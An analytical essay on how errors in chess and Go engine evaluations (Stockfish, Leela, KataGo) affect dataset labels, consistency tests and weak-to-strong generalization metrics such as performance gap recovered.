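Evidence on recent versions of Stockfish is thinner. The blog post *Thinking About Chess Engine Search Depth* (2023) took nine positions from the fifteenth moves of correspondence games. In seven of them, Stockfish had found its depth-50 move much earlier, and in the other two the earlier choices scored almost as well. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared searches of 600 and 10,000 visits for an engine that uses a large network and a small search. They gave the same best move in only 72.4% of positions.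 Deeper search improved this engine's play, raising its average score against a fixed opponent from 0.537 at 400 visits to 0.748 at 1,600.

That doesn't mean that 27.6% of the moves chosen at 600 visits were mistakes, since two different moves can both win.

An engine's settling on a move also doesn't show that it is close to the truth. Guid and Bratko (2017), in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation*, ran Stockfish 8 on a large set of positions from real games. As depth increased, the scores of won positions tended to rise and those of lost positions to fall. They argue that this trend alone makes changes of move rarer at greater depths. The trend also means that scores from different depths are not directly comparable. With a threshold of 1.5 pawns for "winning", a position may cross it at depth 30 just because scores grow with depth.

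### Putting two engines on the same scale

Fluri and colleagues, who tested both Stockfish and Leela, note that the two engines score positions differently, so their scores can't be assumed to share the same units. According to *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*, 0.00 on Stockfish's current scale means an almost certain draw.

Leela's older networks gave an expected result Q between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. Klein reports the formula that turned it into a score:

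$$\text{centipawns} = 111.71 \cdot \tan(1.562 \cdot Q)$$

This formula stretches the ends of the scale. Going from Q = 0 to Q = 0.2 adds about 0.36 pawns to the evaluation, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 4.5. Two engines whose expected results differ by 0.2 could therefore be several pawns apart in a position that both evaluate as nearly won, but only about a third of a pawn apart in a roughly equal one.

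The remedy is to convert each evaluation into a predicted outcome before comparing them. Stockfish can display probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and Leela's current networks predict them, so a researcher can use each engine's most likely outcome as its label. The labels may still differ if one engine gives a 49% probability of a win and the other gives 51%. One label is then wrong, but the disagreement isn't evidence of a serious misjudgement by either engine.

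The comparison should use scores from complete searches. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tried to predict the output of Stockfish 8's evaluation function from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. The worst predictions included many positions where White could take Black's queen. Stockfish automatically searches further during a series of captures, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for the coming loss of the queen, whereas AlphaZero's network does. Much of the disagreement between the raw scores came from this difference and would disappear once Stockfish searched.

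Letting both engines examine the same number of positions doesn't equalize their search budgets, either. Maharaj and colleagues calculated that Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second as Leela on the hardware of a leading engine tournament in 2021.

### How many errors a disagreement implies

Once the labels are outcomes, disagreement puts a lower limit on the number of errors. Let labellers A and B have error rates e_A and e_B, and let them disagree on a share d of the positions. Each position has only one true value, so wherever the labels differ, at least one is wrong. Adding up the errors gives

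$$e_A + e_B \geq d$$

With only two possible labels, such as "White wins" and "White doesn't win", the sum can be exact. Where A and B disagree, one of them must be right, so each disagreement contributes exactly one error. Where they agree, they are either both right, which contributes none, or both wrong, which contributes two. If b is the share of positions on which both are wrong, then

$$e_A + e_B = d + 2b$$

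Suppose two engines label 1,000 positions and disagree on 40, so d is 4%. If they are never wrong together, they produce 40 wrong labels between them and their mean error rate is 2%. If they are both wrong on another 50 positions, b is 5%, they produce 140 wrong labels and their mean error rate is 7%. In both cases the researcher sees 960 agreements and 40 disagreements.

Nor does d show how the errors divide. With b at zero, each engine might be wrong 20 times, or one might be wrong 40 times and the other never. The two error rates can't differ by more than d, though, so two engines that rarely disagree are about equally accurate or equally inaccurate. (With three labels, both engines can be wrong in different ways, one with "win" and the other with "loss" for a drawn position. Each case of this kind adds one more error to the sum.)

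This reasoning applies to best-move labels only when the moves lead to different outcomes. The 27.6% disagreement between 600 and 10,000 visits therefore doesn't establish a mean error rate of at least 13.8%, because every one of those moves might be correct.

If both engines erred independently at the same rate e, they would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of positions and both be wrong on a share b = e². A disagreement of 4% would then mean an error rate of about 2.04% each, and only about four shared errors in 10,000 positions. Without the assumption of independence, the same 4% disagreement is also compatible with a b of 5%.

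### Why engines fail together

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

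Individually, the programs were very reliable. But although they had been written by different students, more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some students had made equivalent mistakes, and some inputs were harder to handle correctly.

Chess and Go engines have more in common than those programs did. Stockfish's developers train its network on Leela's evaluations, and already did when Klein wrote in 2022. If Leela's network overrates a type of position, Stockfish's network learns to overrate it too. Search may then correct only one engine, which would show up as a disagreement, or neither, which would add to b.

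Errors can also pass between versions of the same engine. According to Maharaj and colleagues, Stockfish's developers trained its neural evaluation to predict the score that a moderately deep search would produce using the older, hand-written evaluation function. The network could therefore inherit mistakes that this search hadn't removed.

Two searches by one engine have even more in common, because they use the same network and the same pruning rules. In the fortress that Rybka scored at 6.74 to 6.80 pawns, all the depths agreed on a wrong evaluation. Extra search can even lead an engine away from the right move, as it did for KataGo in some half-point endgames.

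Go programs from different developers share the weakness against cyclic groups, probably because they learned by similar methods. But even very different designs can fail on the same position. Maharaj and colleagues also gave Leela the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle. After searching 60 million positions, it rated the winning knight check at −5.60 and preferred a losing pawn promotion, rated at −4.67. Its policy head had given the check a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture on e3 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went into the capture. Leela found the mate only when the researchers played the first move for it. It then needed 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

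Stockfish neglected the solution because of its rules for ordering and reducing moves, and Leela neglected it because of its network's probabilities. The solution begins by giving up material, and its benefit appears only at the end. Until Stockfish reached depth 37, a comparison of the two engines would have shown them agreeing that White was losing.

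## Can consistency checks expose errors without an answer key?

Comparing two engines doesn't reveal a mistake they share. A consistency check instead compares one engine's evaluations of several positions whose true values must be related. For example, rotating a chess position without pawns by 180° can't change its game-theoretic value. If an engine evaluates one version as a certain win and the other as a draw, at least one evaluation is wrong, and a beginner can see this without knowing who is winning.

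### Rules that the true answers must obey

Fluri and colleagues put such checks into a general form. Let f be the system under test and x₁ to xₙ its inputs. Choose a relation P between inputs that people can verify, and a relation Q that must hold between the correct answers whenever P holds between the inputs. The system is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

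For the pawnless position, P is "x₂ is x₁ rotated by 180°" and Q is "the two answers are equal". P and Q can be other relations too. For example, to be consistent, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. It also puts a lower limit on the size of the error. If two answers should both equal some unknown value v and they differ by g, then

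$$\max\big(|f(x_1) - v|,\ |f(x_2) - v|\big) \geq \frac{g}{2}$$

So if two evaluations differ by 0.6, one of them is off by at least 0.3, whatever v is.

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose individual outputs are hard to check. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1.3 and π − 1.3. Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020), in *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, applied the method to a chess program, and Méndez and colleagues (2023) used it to test Stockfish's evaluations.

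### Four rules for chess

Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines with four rules:

- A forced move changes nothing. Suppose White has only a king, on a1, and a black rook on a8 is giving check while another on c2 guards a2 and b2. White's only legal move is to b1, so the positions before and after it have the same value.
- Without pawns or castling, the board has no direction. A player can rotate it by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, or reflect it along either axis or either diagonal. These seven changes leave the value as it was.
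- Swapping the two sides swaps the result. If White is to move and has an extra pawn on e4, the mirrored position has Black to move with an extra pawn on e5. Black's prospects there must equal White's in the original. This rule works for any position, as long as the castling rights are swapped too.
- The best move preserves the value. If an engine gives Black a 68% chance of winning and recommends a rook move, Black's chance should still be about 68% after that move.

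An engine's estimate may drift slightly under the recommended-move rule even without an error, because uncertainty falls as a game nears its end. Fluri and colleagues estimated this drift at about 1/N per half-move, where N is the number of half-moves left, and did not count changes this small as failures.

The other rules are exact, but only if the positions meet their conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* used a left-right reflection to test language models on chess positions with pawns. The reflection moves a king on its starting square to the d-file, where it can't castle. In 349 of the 500 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the reflection lost, so a difference between the two evaluations could have been correct. The researchers kept only pairs whose two positions Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other, so they relied on an engine to confirm that the positions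 were equivalent.

### Checking Leela against itself

Fluri and colleagues applied the four rules to version 0.29 of Leela, with a search budget of 400 nodes per position. Three of the tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The board-symmetry test needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, giving each side the same four pieces. They compared each position with its seven transformations and recorded the largest difference.

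The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount on Leela's scale from −1 to +1.

| Rule | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
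| Colour mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large violations were rare, but 0.09% of this many positions is still about 180 cases. In the examples Fluri and colleagues illustrate, rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimated winning chance by up to 69 percentage points. Leela recommended the rook move in the fourth rule above in a position from a master game. It gave Black a 68% chance of winning before the move and 0% after it, because the move let White go for mate.

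The rows don't show which kind of position Leela evaluates worst, because the symmetry test had seven chances to find a large difference in each position and its random positions look little like the games Leela learned from. The very low figure for colour mirroring may come from the network's design. AlphaZero-style programs usually orient the board from the perspective of the side to move, which makes a position and its colour-swapped version almost identical as inputs. If Leela does this, it passes the test almost automatically, and the result is little evidence of how well it evaluates positions.

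More search reduced the violations, but slowly. Without search, 11.2% of the recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. That share fell to 0.2% at 400 nodes and 0.03% at 3,200. Across the thresholds that Fluri and colleagues could compare, eight times as much search cut failures to between a third and about a seventh of their previous number, a reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling.

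### Searching for violations

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much rotating it 180° changed Leela's evaluation. The algorithm kept positions with large changes, exchanged pieces between them, and altered them slightly, for example by moving a piece to a neighbouring square. After at most 20 rounds, it started again with new positions, until it had examined 50,000 positions.

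When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. Fluri and colleagues report that the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures, which matches the rates for differences above 0.75, 0.09% in the first run and 0.01% with random sampling. That ratio is imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did because it was looking for large ones.

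These higher percentages show that large inconsistencies remain at a search budget where random sampling finds hardly any. They are not error rates for any natural set of positions, because the algorithm selects for failure and many of the positions it finds may be close variants of one another.

### Stockfish, with two evaluation functions

Fluri and colleagues repeated the tests on Stockfish 15.1, which could use either its neural network or its older hand-written evaluation function, which was removed in Stockfish 16.1. They gave each version enough nodes to score evenly against Leela at 400 nodes in a match of at least 1,000 games. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes and the hand-written one about 4.1 million. They also tested the hand-written version with 81,000 nodes to separate the effect of the evaluation function from that of the search. The percentages below are for differences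 above 0.5.

| Stockfish 15.1 evaluation | Nodes | Board symmetry | Recommended move | Forced move | Colour mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 81,000 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Hand-written | 4.1 million | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Hand-written | 81,000 | 6.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

At equal playing strength, the version with the hand-written evaluation function was more consistent, so match results don't predict how an engine will do on these checks. Fluri and colleagues see slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function. With 81,000 nodes, the two functions perform about equally on recommended moves and colour mirroring, but the hand-written one fails almost four times as often on board symmetry, so the evaluation function clearly matters there.

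Stockfish's percentages are much higher than Leela's, but the engines can't be compared directly. Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's scale, and Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning as soon as its score is high enough. Leela gives the equivalent score, +1, only when it has found a forced mate. The differences between Stockfish's evaluations are therefore larger on this scale.

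### Does an inconsistency mean that the engine has a fault?

Méndez and colleagues ran Stockfish 15 at depth 10 and reported many inconsistencies. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced these results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), then asked whether the inconsistencies matter in practice. They objected that depth 10 is too shallow and that the test set included randomly generated positions and mate problems. They also interviewed four strong chess players, two of them grandmasters, who all said that depth 10 was not enough for any use.

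In the reproduced test, a pair counted as a failure only if its scores differed by more than a fixed number of centipawns and by more than a fixed share of their combined size. The second condition allows scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns to pass, since both mean an easy win. With the loosest limits, 100 centipawns and half the combined size, 10.5% of colour-swapped pairs failed at depth 10. Greater depth alone did not help, as the failure rate for colour swaps on the original positions rose by about 7 percentage points on average at greater depth.

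The failures became much rarer when Martin and colleagues used positions from real games and a search depth of 20. On 21,000 positions from Lichess, hardly any reflected pairs failed once the limit was above 30 centipawns. They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every position, the violations stopped beyond some depth.

One example comes from a game by Magnus Carlsen. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 scored the position at +0.66 and its colour-swapped version at −2.17 instead of −0.66. The same pair passed the check at depths 19 and 21. A researcher who labelled positions at depth 20 and counted anything beyond 1.5 pawns as decisive would have labelled only the colour-swapped version decisive.

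Martin and colleagues traced many of these differences to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, which affects which lines Stockfish prunes. They modified the program to list the moves of both positions in matching order. At depth 10, this eliminated 95% of the differences between random positions and their colour-swapped versions, and 64% for positions from Lichess. The change had much less effect at depth 20, where it eliminated only about 10% and 5%, although about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

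Stockfish's developers call the behaviour a feature, not a bug, because forcing a consistent order would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is a sensible view for them, but a researcher who records the evaluation as a label gets a wrong number whether or not the developers would want to fix the cause.

### Adding meaningless stones in Go

Go has fewer exact rules of this kind, but some moves obviously make no difference. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two such moves to positions from real games and looked for cases where a program's evaluation or chosen move became badly wrong.

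They used a stronger "examiner", KataGo with a 40-block network and 800 simulations, to decide which stones were meaningless. A move counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated winning chance by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing. In the tests of Go programs, they also required the stone to lie inside one player's territory.

The examiner could misread the altered position too, so they gave it a hint. They made it consider a*, its best move in the original position, even if its search would have neglected that move. If V is the winning chance of the side to move and T(s′,a*) is the result of playing a* in the altered position s′, the examiner's evaluation becomes

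$$\max\big(V(s'),\ 1 - V(T(s',a^*))\big)$$

In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. KataGo with 50 simulations found this move in the original position. After two meaningless stones were added elsewhere, it played at E11 to save four black stones and gave up the much larger gain at E1.

Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the examiner to evaluate, so Lan and colleagues first screened them with the program under test. They wanted positions where the program's evaluation differed from the examiner's by at least 0.5, but the examiner's differed by at most 0.1 from its evaluation of the original position. In any such case, the program's evaluation of the altered position must differ by at least 0.4 from the examiner's evaluation of the original, which they already had. This quick check eliminated more than 99% of the candidates.

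They counted an attack as successful if it found one suitable position anywhere in a game. Adding one or two stones to positions from 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games gave these results.

| KataGo simulations | Games with a badly wrong evaluation | Games with a badly wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The figures for 50 simulations correspond to 11 and 13 games, each with hundreds of thousands of candidate positions, so they don't measure how often KataGo misjudges an ordinary position. The search budgets are also very small, and anyone using KataGo for labels would probably allow more than 50 simulations.

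This check depends on the examiner's judgement, so unlike the chess rules, it doesn't prove an error. Lan and colleagues therefore showed 100 examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They could confirm every mistake that KataGo or another program had made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because these were subtler.

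*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* objects that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives recent moves as input as well as the stones on the board, so the altered history implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. The paper adds that an attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

Lan and colleagues' results partly support the point about move history. They found that the programs relied too much on the last move, so they tried averaging the move probabilities from KataGo's raw network with those it gave for a reordered history. With one added stone, they then misled the network in 58% of games, down from 84%. With up to two, they still misled it in 89%, down from 100%. The objection about forcing moves matters less for labels than for matches, because a dataset can contain positions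 that no opponent could force, and the engine still has to evaluate them correctly.

### What the checks miss

A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it finds every error. The exact chess rules are sound but far from complete, since a useless engine that evaluated every position as 0 would pass them all. Of the six language models tested in *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent under four kinds of change to the positions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to Stockfish's evaluations.

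Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. Fluri and colleagues also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on forecasting questions. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups shows how a serious error can pass a symmetry test. A ring of stones is still a ring after a rotation or reflection, so a network that misjudges it in one orientation may misjudge it in all eight. By default, KataGo also averages its move probabilities over the board's symmetries, which removes differences between orientations but leaves any mistake they share.

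A check designed for this flaw works better. For example, the study of KataGo's activations compared complete rings with broken ones. But the researchers had to suspect that rings were the problem before they could design that comparison.

Following a game forward can expose the error even if no one suspects it beforehand. If a player always chooses a best move, the game-theoretic value for that player can never fall, because the player's own moves preserve it and the opponent's replies can only preserve or raise it. So when KataGo plays its own recommended moves and its estimated winning chance collapses, as it typically did shortly before a cyclic capture, one of its evaluations or moves was almost certainly wrong.

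The drop in evaluation doesn't show where the error occurred, since most of the confident estimates before it may have been correct. The method also needs an opponent who makes the capture. If KataGo plays both sides and misses the capture for both, the ring may survive and the evaluation may never drop.

Comparing only neighbouring positions can miss a slow decline. Suppose an engine's evaluation falls from 0.9 to 0 over 30 moves, by 0.03 each time. No single step exceeds a limit of 0.05. Comparing the first and last evaluations directly would catch the change, but the check would be less sound because some large changes aren't errors. A reasonable engine that starts at 0.4 because it is unsure will often end at 0 when the game turns out to be a draw.

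### When a violation changes a label

Suppose a researcher labels a position a win if Leela's evaluation is above 0.5, a loss if it is below −0.5, and a draw otherwise. If Leela gives a position 0.62 and its mirror image 0.85, the evaluations differ by 0.23 but both positions are labeled wins. Near a threshold, even a difference of 0.02 can change the label.

The widest class, "draw", covers a range of 1.0, so only a difference above 1.0 guarantees that the labels disagree. In the symmetry test, fewer than 20 of the 200,000 positions had a difference that large. Smaller differences can also cross a threshold, so the number of positions with conflicting labels could be much higher. That number can't be calculated from the table; a researcher would have to convert each evaluation to a label and count the conflicts.

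If a dataset stores the evaluations themselves, any difference between the values for a position and its rotation reveals an error. If the two get 0.2 and 0.3, at least one of the numbers is wrong by 0.05 or more, even though both positions would be labelled as draws. If the dataset stores best moves instead, a move that changes after rotation proves an error only if the two moves lead to different outcomes.

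## How do engine errors distort labels and the results measured with them?

When an engine labels a dataset, its errors are treated as correct answers. How much they distort a result depends on how common they are and whether the models being tested make the same errors.

### How much search goes into a label

Large datasets leave little time to compute each label. Ruoss and colleagues used the December 2023 version of Stockfish 16 to produce the 15.3 billion move evaluations in their ChessBench dataset. At 50 milliseconds each, the evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days of uninterrupted computation, or about 24 years, and at half a second each they would have taken 243 years.

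Smaller studies also use short searches. *Beyond Accuracy* compared language models' evaluations with those of Stockfish 16.1. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write short programs that recognise features of good positions, and used engines to determine which positions were good. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to measure how strongly fights in different parts of a Go board affect one another.

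| Study | Game | Engine | Search per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | chess | Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per board and per legal move |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | chess | Stockfish 16.1 | depth 10, or 12 for forced moves |
| Press and Golubev | chess | Stockfish 18 | depth 12, with a depth-18 check of test positions |
| Press and Golubev | Go | KataGo, 18-block network | 128 visits for test positions |
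| Press and Golubev | draughts | Ponder | depth 8 |
| Cerioli and colleagues | Go | KataGo 1.16.4 | 100 visits, or 10 after adding a stone |

All four chess players interviewed by Martin and colleagues considered a depth-10 search too shallow for any use. Whether a short search is good enough depends on what researchers do with the result. Cerioli and colleagues used 10-visit KataGo searches to predict who would end up owning each point on the board. They placed a stone on a random empty point, recorded how the predictions changed, and averaged the changes over many stones and then over many games. Averaging removes much of the random error in a 10-visit search, but not errors that KataGo makes in the same direction every time, as it may with cyclic groups. The researchers also compared KataGo's predictions with Leela Zero's, but Leela Zero has trouble with cyclic groups too.

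Some errors come from the labelling procedure. Stockfish stores earlier results in a cache, and Ruoss and colleagues did not clear it between evaluations of a position's legal moves. They note that this makes evaluations of the first moves less accurate than those of later moves, which benefit from the cached results. A move's label therefore depends slightly on the order in which the moves were evaluated.

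Better labels did not clearly produce better models in their experiments. They trained models with 9 million parameters on labels made with four time limits, then tested them on 1,000 puzzles. The models solved 84.0% of the puzzles with labels from 0.05 seconds per evaluation, 85.4% and 84.3% with the two intermediate limits, and 83.3% with 0.5 seconds. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that labels from short searches did little harm when used to train a small model, but they don't show that such labels are good enough for testing one. A small model makes many errors of its own, which could hide any benefit from better labels.

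### Good moves marked wrong

A test that accepts only one of several equally good moves can mark a model down even when the engine has made no error.

Suppose a test's answer key lists the engine's choice of move for each position, and that 60% of the positions have one winning move and 40% have two. A perfect player who chooses at random between winning moves will match the key in 80% of positions. A weaker model that has learned the engine's preferences plays a non-winning move in 5% of positions and the engine's choice in the rest, so it matches the key in 95%. The weaker model scores 15 points higher, although every label in the key is a winning move.

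Tied moves affect ChessBench's "action accuracy", the share of positions in which a model chooses Stockfish's best move. One of the 9-million-parameter models scored 63.0% while solving 83.3% of the puzzles. Some of the other 37% must be real mistakes, but the score doesn't separate them from moves that were just as good. Ruoss and colleagues show a position in which their model began a mate in five instead of a mate in three. The two moves tie in ChessBench, so only the one that happened to be picked as the best move counts as correct.

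Best-move labels also give a model less information to learn from. With 40 million training examples each, a model trained on position values played about 264 Elo points better than one trained only on Stockfish's chosen moves, and a model trained on move values played about 252 points better. The researchers think much of this difference arises because best-move labels don't show how bad the other moves are.

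Researchers can deal with ties between good moves in two ways. With a tablebase or solver, they can accept every move that preserves the game-theoretic value, as Husna and Müller did for Go endgames. Without one, they can keep only positions in which the engine finds a single good move. Press and Golubev did this in chess by requiring the best move to score between +75 and +125 centipawns and the second-best at least 75 centipawns less. This avoids most ties, but the selection then depends as much on the engine's evaluation of the second-best move as on its evaluation of the best.

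### When the errors are independent

The simplest case to calculate is a test with two possible labels, such as "White wins" and "White doesn't win". Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. Assume a label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is right.

The test gives the model credit in two situations. In one, the model and the label are both right, which happens on a share (1 − e)a of positions. In the other, both are wrong, which happens on a share e(1 − a). With only two labels, two wrong answers must match. The measured accuracy m is the sum:

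$$m = (1-e)a + e(1-a) = e + (1-2e)a$$

If 3% of binary labels are wrong, and these errors are independent of the model's own, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 92.3%, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that guesses at random still scores 50%. Independent label errors therefore move scores towards 50% but keep the models in the same order. A researcher who knows the label error rate e can recover the true accuracy a from the measured accuracy m with a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e).

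With more than two labels, the engine and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. If their wrong answers match with probability q, the measured accuracy is (1 − e)a + qe(1 − a), which is still linear in a as long as q is the same for every model.

HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the better one, gives a rough test of the formula outside games. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for wrong labels among the 8,535 test pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, confirmed 191. The researchers reversed 142 of these labels and dropped the other 49 pairs. A model trained on the uncorrected data agreed with 69.2% of the labels in the corrected test set and with 69.0% of the 142 reversed labels. It was therefore about as accurate where the original label had been wrong as elsewhere, as expected if its errors are independent of the label errors.

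With a = 69.2% and e = 1.7%, the formula predicts a score of 68.5% on the original labels, and the model scored 68.45%. The agreement is encouraging, but 142 pairs is a small sample, and an AI judge can be wrong too. Engine errors may also be less independent than this agreement suggests, for reasons that matter most in weak-to-strong experiments.

### What happens to the performance gap recovered

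In a weak-to-strong experiment, a strong student learns from a weak supervisor's labels. In the method of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisor and a second copy of the strong model both learn from ground-truth labels. This second copy, the ceiling, shows how well the strong model can do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the accuracies of supervisor, student and ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{supervisor}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

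A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. Suppose the true accuracies are 70% for the supervisor, 85% for the student and 95% for the ceiling. The student has closed 15 of the 25 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.60.

If an engine with a 3% error rate supplies the test labels, and its errors are independent of all three models' errors, the measured accuracies become 68.8%, 82.9% and 92.3%. PGR is 14.1/23.5, which is still 0.60. In general, the e in the formula cancels when we subtract one accuracy from another, and the factor (1 − 2e) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Independent label errors shrink the gaps, which makes PGR slightly noisier but doesn't bias it.

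### Copied errors

In these experiments, though, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the engine labels both the training data and the test data, the ceiling model can learn the engine's errors. Random errors that depend on how the search unfolded are hard to learn. But if the engine labels every fortress of a certain kind as a win, the model can learn that pattern, and the test will then score its wrong answers as correct.

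Let c be the share of positions on which the model and the label are both wrong. The label is wrong on a share e of positions, so the model is right and loses credit on a share e − c. It gains credit that it doesn't deserve on a share c. Therefore

$$m = a - (e - c) + c = a - e + 2c$$

For a given true accuracy, each percentage point of copied errors adds two points to the measured accuracy. If the ceiling copies the engine on two of the three percentage points of wrong labels, it scores 95 − 3 + 4 = 96%, above its true accuracy. The other two scores stay at 68.8% and 82.9%, so PGR falls to 14.1/27.2, or about 0.52.

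The table keeps the true accuracies at 70%, 85% and 95% and varies which models copy two percentage points of the engine's errors. Any model that doesn't copy has independent errors.

| Models that copy | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.8% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 0.60 |
| ceiling | 68.8% | 82.9% | 96.0% | 0.52 |
| supervisor and student | 71.0% | 86.0% | 92.3% | 0.70 |
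| all three | 71.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 0.60 |

If the supervisor is too weak to learn the engine's subtler errors, it can't pass them on to the student, so it is plausible that only the ceiling model copies them.

PGR is too high when the supervisor learns the engine's errors and passes them to the student but the ceiling doesn't learn them. This could happen if the researchers trained the ceiling on tablebase values and used an engine for everything else. The supervisor and student are then marked correct when they repeat the engine's errors, and the student appears closer to the ceiling than it is.

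In the standard method, both the supervisor and the ceiling train on the supposed ground truth, so the bias could be positive or negative, or it could be small if all three models copy the engine's errors to a similar extent. A researcher can't tell which case applies without true values for some positions.

Comparisons between training methods are safer than the PGR values. Two students with the same supervisor and ceiling have the same denominator, so a ceiling that copies errors reduces both PGRs by the same factor and can't change their order. The order can change if one student copies more errors than the other. For example, a student with 84% true accuracy scores one point higher than a student with 85% if the first student copies one more percentage point of the engine's errors. Large differences would keep their order. For language tasks, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that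 ordinary training on weak labels typically recovers about half of the gap, while a method that encourages confident predictions recovers nearly 80%.

Repeated testing can strengthen the bias. The researchers in that study checked students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. If the ground truth came from an engine, such testing would tend to favour methods whose students reproduce the engine's errors.

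Copied errors can affect other studies too. Press and Golubev asked whether the features that scored well in their test also help to choose good moves. They combined sets of ten features into simple evaluation functions, fitted the weights to Stockfish's evaluations, and counted how often each function agreed with Stockfish on the better of two continuations. Higher-scoring sets agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66. They call this a test of objective move quality, but Stockfish supplied both the training values and the answers, so a function that had learned one of Stockfish's errors would be marked correct for repeating it.

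Their study with human players depends less on the engine, but its evidence is weaker. Fifteen titled players made 232 choices between two explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.8% to 71.5%, so it just includes an even split.

Some evidence of copied errors comes from language-model benchmarks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a method from educational testing to estimate models' abilities from their answers to individual questions. Some reward models, which score chatbot answers for use in training, agreed with wrong labels unusually often. Training on data with the same errors would explain this. Land also found that new benchmarks often reuse questions from older ones without checking the labels, so one error can end up in several training and test sets.

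### A student better than the engine

If an engine mislabels 3% of the positions in a test, a model that is right on every position scores 97%, while an exact copy of the engine scores 100% because it repeats the engine's errors.

Engine errors can make the student in a weak-to-strong experiment look worse than it is. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the ceiling model has copied the engine completely, so its true accuracy is 97%. The student reaches 98%, with errors independent of the engine's. It is better than the ceiling, so its true PGR is 28/27, or 1.04. But when all three are scored against the engine's labels, the ceiling gets 100%, the student 95.1% and the supervisor 68.8%, for a PGR of 0.84. A researcher would conclude that the student had failed to close the last sixth of the gap.

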